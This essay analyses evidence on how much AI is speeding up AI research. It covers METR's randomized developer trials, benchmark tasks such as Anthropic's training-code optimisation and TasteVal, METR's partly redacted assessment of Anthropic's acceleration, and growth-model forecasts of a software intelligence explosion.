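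Changes in those shares are evidence about σ. Suppose a company spends equally on labor and experimental compute, and AI then makes research labor ten times cheaper. If σ is 0.5, labor's share of spending falls to 24%. If σ is 1, it stays at 50%, and if σ is 2, it rises to 91%. A developer could track these shares as AI took over more of the work, but it would need a sound measure of uplift to know how much cheaper research labor had become. It could also check its records for how long experiments wait for chips and how often small runs correctly predicted the results of large ones.

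None of this would show how research would progress with thousands of times as much labor. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though METR was not confident of this, and the company's stock of chips is still growing. An experiment that gave teams different amounts of labor and chips would be better evidence than any budget, but only within the range it covered.

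The table's second and third rows show how much that range matters. Doubling the labor raises research effort 1.40-fold if σ is 0.83 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1. With four times the labor, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported, research effort rises 1.9-fold or 2.0-fold. No company can measure its research effort finely enough to detect differences this small, but with 100,000 times the labor, research effort rises 20-fold if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if σ is 1.

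## Trials and timed tasks that measure how much AI speeds up research

A trial that randomly assigns which tasks people do with or without AI can show how fast they would have worked without it. A company's budget can't show this. METR has run two such trials, both with software developers. Programming is a large part of AI research and is easier to time than the rest.

### Developers with and without AI

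The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers, each with years of experience on a large open-source project, listed real tasks they had to do, such as bug fixes and new features. METR's researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools on. Most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, which includes an interview with one of the researchers, the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

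Those tools are long out of date, but the developers couldn't tell whether AI had helped them, which is still a reason to be wary of the gains that AI companies' staff report.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals range from a clear decrease in time to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

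METR thinks the true gain was larger than the trial measured, because the people who expected the most from AI stayed away. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

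Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves the most time can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine 10-hour tasks on which AI saves an hour each, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI saves 27 of the 110 hours, or about 25%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems make the results hard to interpret in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Using AI can also change the work. Kwa reports that the 10 developers he could compare in the 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI.

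The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speed-up was 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speed-up on those tasks supports METR's explanation, but the reanalysis can't show how much AI would have helped on tasks that nobody submitted.

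METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable". METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or a fixed set of tasks that developers can't choose from. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruiting harder and the results less precise.

### Anthropic's training-code task

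AI companies can avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers by testing the AI alone. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

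The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is. Code that spends 98% of its time on avoidable work can be made 50 times faster, but code that good engineers have already tuned, with only 20% waste left, can be made at most 1.25 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up and says it is more informative to compare models with each other, or with a person on the same task. By that second comparison, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person given a day to far better in under a year.

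Anthropic also ran a longer project in which a team of Claude agents worked on getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

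### Choosing experiments

A model that writes code faster than anyone might still waste chip time on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), the newest test, is meant to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models, and each run can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

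Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

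Measured against the expert's final score, the models' scores in the same runs have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. The compute multiplier and the final score can show different trends because scores usually rise quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose an expert has 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that stays 11% ahead reaches 100 points after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2 although its final score is only 1.11 times the expert's. The multiplier is more useful to a forecaster if the aim is to get the same discoveries sooner, but the final score matters more if progress needs results that the experts couldn't reach at all.

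The models also won without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with an invented component. Most were standard recipes or combinations of published methods. This is only weak evidence that the models lack originality, because the human experts didn't invent anything either, and few people would in 40 chip-hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method. But a loss of about half is plausible, since researchers at the frontier rarely have a clear score to work towards.

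### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other how to detect when the data fed to a model no longer resemble what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and the open internet to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

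They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, debugging rented chips, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and kept going in the same direction. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

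Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. I'm less worried about bias because the verdicts were not close.

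They weren't close. The agents' own AI reviewer also didn't accept a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, though it might have rejected even a good one.

The same model, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, close to the best human experts. It could design good experiments when it had a known score to aim for, but it failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The models showed weak statistical judgment in both tests. Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

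AI models' judgment about what to do next in research may be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had various Claude models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

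People disagree about how much these failures would slow an AI company down. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If very little does, an AI could drive rapid progress without writing a good conference paper.

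### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of that work 50 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 1.6 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 21.6 hours, which is about 4.6 times faster overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table shows how the overall speedup changes as the unchanged part shrinks.

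| Share of the work that AI doesn't speed up | Speed-up if the rest runs 50 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |
| 2% | 25 | 50 |
| 1% | 34 | 100 |
| 0% | 50 | no limit |

When AI leaves a large part of a project unchanged, further speeding up the rest has a limited effect. If AI sped up 80% of the work by the factor of 3 in Anthropic's 2025 result, the project would run 2.1 times faster. With the factor of 52 from 2026, it would run 4.6 times faster. A 17-fold improvement on the task would therefore only about double the project's speed, and a further tenfold improvement would add less than 10%.

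The smaller the share of research that AI doesn't speed up, the more sensitive the forecast is to that share's exact size. A developer who knows only that it is between 1% and 5% has to allow for an overall speedup of anywhere from 14 to 34 times. Timed tasks do little to narrow that range, because they measure the part that AI already does well.

The unchanged part can also grow. Anthropic says its staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. If the project above needed 10 extra hours of review, it would take 31.6 hours and the speed-up would fall to 3.2. Some of the AI's output may also be unusable. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, would not be merged into the real project.

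Amdahl's law does assume that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Researchers can change the mix, for instance by running many cheap analyses in place of one long discussion about which to run. Kwa uses a formula that allows for this, based on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between the kinds of work that AI speeds up and those it doesn't. For the example, it gives:

speed-up = (0.8 × 50^(σ−1) + 0.2)^(1/(σ−1))

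If σ is 0, the mix is fixed and the answer is still 4.6. It rises to about 10 if σ is 0.5, and to about 23 as σ approaches 1. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5 for coding and other research work at Anthropic. If the mix were fixed and researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code, but Anthropic reports an eightfold rise. The weakness in his argument is that much of the extra code may be barely useful. He mentions colleagues at METR who had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

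All of these figures are for labor. Experiments still have to wait for chips, so a company gains less than its researchers do.

### Randomising labor and computing power

No test so far has measured r, the returns to research. Chan and colleagues point out that past data can't separate software progress from growth in computing power. An experimenter could separate them by setting the inputs.

One proposal would give research teams computing budgets of random sizes and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Related proposals would test how much of past software progress actually came from better training data, and whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

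To identify the returns, an experiment would have to vary labor as well. It could have four groups: a standard team with standard chips, one with ten times the labor, one with ten times the chips, and one with ten times both. The two groups in which only one input changes would show σ for labor and chips. The group with ten times both has ten times the research effort whatever σ is, so its pace gives λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it improves the software 6.3 times as fast as the standard team, λ is 0.8. Finding β would require another comparison, in which some teams start from software that others have already improved.

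With AI agents as the teams, running eight tasks six times each in all four groups would cost about $300,000 at Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, if ten times the labor means ten times the spending on AI usage. With human experts, the same design would cost a little under $10 million, nearly all of it in salaries. Only a handful of companies could afford to test the results at full scale, since Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024.

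Nobody appears to have published a trial that varies both inputs, for people or for AI agents. The closest is a side experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn, who kept the chip budget fixed and varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 could think. More thinking raised the compute multiplier. In the most extreme version, the model had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It used chips 1.38 times as efficiently as at its normal maximum setting, for 53% more total cost. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

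A full experiment's results would apply only to the AI systems that took part and to small training runs, where Gundlach and co-authors found slower software progress. But the version with agents is cheap enough for a developer to repeat with every new model, and repeating it would show whether the returns rise or fall as the models improve.

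## Measurements of the speed-up inside AI companies

No AI company has published an experiment of that kind on its own research. The closest substitute is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis.

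The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in each kind of training, headcount, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and spending on AI agents over time. Anthropic refused a few requests because it thought the information was too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to, so it had to judge them from records and interviews.

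Three of those models were better than anything the public had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs finished between July and October. An outsider who follows product launches would miss them, but Anthropic's staff could already use them to build the next generation. METR placed each one on the timeline at the date most employees got access to it.

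### The benchmark trend

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures progress on benchmarks. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

thezvi points out that the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's tests. They also help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose a company has been gaining 10 points a year. If it jumps 10 points at once and then returns to its old pace, it is 20 points up after a year, the same as if its pace had doubled. After six months, however, it is 15 points up if it jumped and 10 if its pace doubled. Only a series of models can separate the two cases, and the three new ones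 made a lasting change look more likely.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choices METR made in its analysis. One of these is an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. A model that starts to solve the hardest tasks earns a few points if they are only slightly harder than the rest, and many if they are much harder. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

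When METR pooled the models of all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. For example, a company whose scores appear to go from rising 10 points a year to rising 19 is improving 1.9 times as fast, but if its scores were really rising 13.5 points a year before, it is improving only 1.4 times as fast. METR also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own trend may be the better guide.

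METR then formed an overall judgment, with a range of 1.3 to 3, from the benchmarks and everything else it saw. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects only the choices in the benchmark analysis, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| METR's estimate | Value | Range | What the range means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | error in each model's score |
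| Growth of AECI under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 | different assumptions |
| Growth of the index, all developers' models | 1.4 | – | – |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 | values that would not surprise METR |

The last row is the judgment of most of the team, though some members disagreed. Well-specified tasks have answers that a program or another model can grade. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, gives the team's reason for finding a large acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a much faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Much of the evidence that persuaded most of the team otherwise is not public.

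### Why METR credits AI

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in it, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth in training compute brings steady gains in capability, so it can explain a faster pace only if the growth itself sped up. In the line that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to public models, each doubling of training compute went with about 4.5 more index points. At that rate, a company that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19 would need two extra doublings a year to account for the difference. If its training compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to be growing sixteenfold.

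Other causes are harder to exclude. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

The 80% applies to the extra pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, the extra is 1.0 times the old pace and AI supplies 0.8 of that, so without AI the company would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is 1.3, AI supplies 0.24 times the old pace, and if it is 3, AI supplies 1.6 times the old pace. So even if the 80% is exactly right, AI's contribution could differ almost sevenfold within the range that METR considers unsurprising.

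METR called the figure substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but running more experiments speeds up progress only if enough of them produce useful results.

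### Bottlenecks and autonomous work

METR examined whether algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data might stop further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times in eleven weeks as more detailed information came in, and it said it had little confidence in the current version.

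The acceleration so far comes mainly from AI helping people with their research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions might come soon.

The twofold pace therefore applies to the period of partial automation, when the human share of the work still limits the company. Forecasters can use it as a starting speed for the months before the threshold. Because of Amdahl's law, it is little help in predicting how much faster the work would go once people no longer held it back.

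METR's estimate may be too high for work in general, because AECI over-represents tasks with checkable answers and models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. It may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In return for access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating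 AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Of the missing figures, the estimates of algorithmic progress matter most to a forecaster. The growth of AECI combines the effects of software, computing power and data. To calculate r, the returns to research, a forecaster needs the growth of software efficiency alone and the growth of research input over the same months. METR saw figures relevant to both, but nobody outside can repeat the calculation.

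Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a real drawback of publication, but it applies more strongly to the methods behind the speed-up than to a growth rate alone. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

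Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August risk report, that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

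Anthropic and its assessor nearly agree on the size of the speed-up. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies, because both worked from the company's records.

METR's position also matters when judging its findings. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR itself disclosed the conflict and the dropped check, which counts in its favor, but outsiders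 still need evidence they can examine.

### What the other inside measures count

Other figures that companies publish about AI's role in their research range from a quarter of the work to a twelvefold gain. Much of the difference arises because the figures measure different things.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | how fast the company's models improve |
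| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | share of AI research work that Claude leads |
| Merged code at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | code per contributor per day |
| Anthropic staff polls | about 12 times | staff's own estimate of how much more they get done |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 46% success in October 2026, 23% in March | two- to four-hour tasks that agents complete |

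Anthropic introduced the Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does it under human supervision. It doesn't measure how quickly the work gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time at all, staff who did the other 74% as before could finish at most 1.35 times as much. Supervision takes time, so the real gain from this part would be smaller. But the index doesn't count AI's help with the work that people still lead, which METR considers the main source of the speed-up. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how generously a model judges could look like a change in automation.

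Someone had to accept merged code, whereas maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's checks. But eight times as much merged code does not mean eight times as much research. The uplift that Kwa estimated can follow from the eightfold figure if σ in the formula, here between coding and other research work, is 1. In that case, a researcher who used to spend half her time on code and now produces eight times as much code gets 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much done overall. If code used to take a quarter of her time, she gets 8^0.25, or 1.7, times as much done. The calculation already allows for the falling value of extra code, but it needs the share of time that researchers originally spent on code, which a company has to measure before its staff start relying on AI.

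The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to estimate how much more productive they were with the company's most capable internal model than without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had already given little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and its review cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect. Still, if staff make similar errors each time, the doubling may be better evidence than the twelvefold figure itself.

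OpenAI's main claim, announced in September 2026, is that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Its internal data seem less impressive than the label. Agents succeed on fewer than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

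An agent's success rate is also a poor measure of the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. With a 23% success rate, the person spends 2.8 hours per task on average, a speed-up of 1.07 times. With a 46% success rate, the average is 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Doubling the success rate makes an almost useless tool moderately helpful, but it does not come close to doubling research speed.

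### From a twelvefold gain to a twofold speed-up

A 12-fold individual gain is compatible with a twofold company speed-up. Cotra works backwards from the company's figure to estimate the individual gain it would require. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so all the extra progress has to come from software. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

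Software progress in turn takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments keep growing at the old rate, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that labor has to rise about 10 times in total, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. She finds this surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12.

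The fit depends heavily on the last step. Suppose software efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, with λ and β both equal to 1, and the pace of software progress then doubles. Research effort has to double at once, which takes 4 times the labor. Efficiency now grows ninefold a year, so effort must also grow ninefold instead of threefold. After six months, effort has to be 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been, which takes 12 times the labor, and after a full year it takes 36 times. A poll result of 5 or 30 would also have fitted some plausible starting date, so the match with 12 adds little evidence.

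According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a company whose engineers work 1.6 times as fast because of AI makes overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms probably account for 60% to 80% of all progress. Suppose faster engineering raises total research labor 1.4-fold. Raising 1.4 to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent, means algorithms improve about 1.2 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress is then about 1.14 times as fast.

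If the uplift to all research labor really were 12, the same calculation would make software progress 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 3 times as fast, the top of METR's range. A twofold pace is therefore too slow for a true twelvefold uplift, unless ideas have already become harder to find. Alternatively, staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, or count only the tasks where it helps most. To find out which is true, a developer would have to measure uplift properly, which the trials show has become difficult.

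### Doubts about the cause and the trend

The strongest criticism of METR's 80% estimate came three weeks after its report. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but research also needs compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more compute. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

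He uses Greenblatt's rule, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If AI doubles labor and nothing else changes, software improves 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, software improves twice as fast as it did originally. AI's labor then accounts for 0.46 of the extra 1.0, and the added compute accounts for the rest.

One answer is that AI caused that part too, because the company would not have bought the extra chips without it. Crediting AI with the chips makes sense for predicting what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI tools. But for forecasting the first months after the threshold, when the number of chips barely changes, only the 0.46 is relevant. Tadepalli's argument starts from an incentive, so someone with access to Anthropic's accounts could check whether the company acted on it.

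His point also weakens Cotra's calculation. If labor and research compute matter equally and research compute grows at the old rate, doubling software progress takes four times the labor. If research compute has doubled as well, it takes only twice the labor. Staff who report a 12-fold gain would then be even further above what the company's pace requires.

Ramez Naam doubts the trend itself. In September 2026, before METR's report, he asked where the intelligence explosion was, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October estimate is double its March figure, which counts against that reading. Naam also had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models. thezvi accepts that the view that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace is defensible for people who see only public models, but says it isn't once internal models are included.

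METR's result does not refute Naam's main argument, however, which was that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be several times larger to sustain an explosion. METR estimates that a trend line became about twice as steep in October 2025. That single change shows that progress got faster, but if the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper without extra people or chips, and Anthropic was adding both. METR thinks some growth rates have risen again, which would be better evidence on this question, but a reader can't tell which rates rose or by how much. Even so, the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

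Public data have a similar weakness. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit each of its measures well, so it could not pin down a precise growth rate. The move to reasoning models also came in the same few months as several other changes, including more computing power spent on running models and heavier use of reinforcement learning after the main training run. A trend line can't show how much each change contributed. METR has the same problem with late 2025, when it thinks both AI and other causes had an effect.

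*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Each discovery in such a count has to be new, while a benchmark rewards a model for finding answers that people already know. But the count treats large and small discoveries alike unless someone weights them, and it leaves out the training methods that AI companies keep secret. Public discoveries could speed up while Anthropic's training software does not, or the reverse.

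Anthropic's decisions will make its pace harder to measure. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned, so that the company could first improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't audit the delay. If a six-week delay reduced a year's progress proportionally, a company moving at twice its old pace would appear to be moving at 1.8 times that pace. An analyst using only release dates could mistake the delay for falling returns to research.

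## Forecasts of the speed-up and how earlier ones turned out

METR's estimate describes a company where people still do much of the research. To predict the pace after AI has taken over all of it, forecasters put estimated inputs into growth models or ask informed people for probabilities.

### A forecast from four inputs

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from the day an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is full automation, which comes later than the capability threshold. Research labor rises 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed. They then use a version of Jones's growth equation, with four inputs, to calculate how software efficiency changes over time.

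| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up compares software progress on the first day with its pace in 2020–2024. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that such systems would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of past progress, so with fixed chips an overall speed-up of 5 requires a software speed-up of 10. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8 to be conservative. Weaker AI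 systems might already have found many of the easy improvements.

Their r covers research labor alone, with chips fixed. Like Eth and Davidson, they started from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and made the same adjustments, using a single number for each. They raised the estimate to 4 to account for more capable AI researchers and gains after the main training run, then lowered it to 1.7 because the stock of chips is fixed. They lowered it again to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software improves.

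Davidson and Houlden estimated how far AI software is from its limits by comparing AI training with human learning. Training such a system might take 10^28 calculations, and they estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24. AI software could therefore improve about 10,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as people do. They then listed ways to beat human learning, such as more relevant data, and put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

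The last input, p, sets how much a sudden increase in labor helps. If a company doubles its research labor overnight and p is 0.3, software improves 1.23 times as fast.

### One run of the model

Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency, counted broadly, has recently doubled every three months. Since software supplied half of all progress, eight doublings of software are worth one year of AI progress. With every input at its middle value, the first doubling takes 11 days, and the run continues like this:

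| Months since the start | Years of AI progress made | Software speed-up at that moment | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 5.0 | 2 | 11 | 0.98 |
| 7.3 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.87 |
| 10.3 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.72 |

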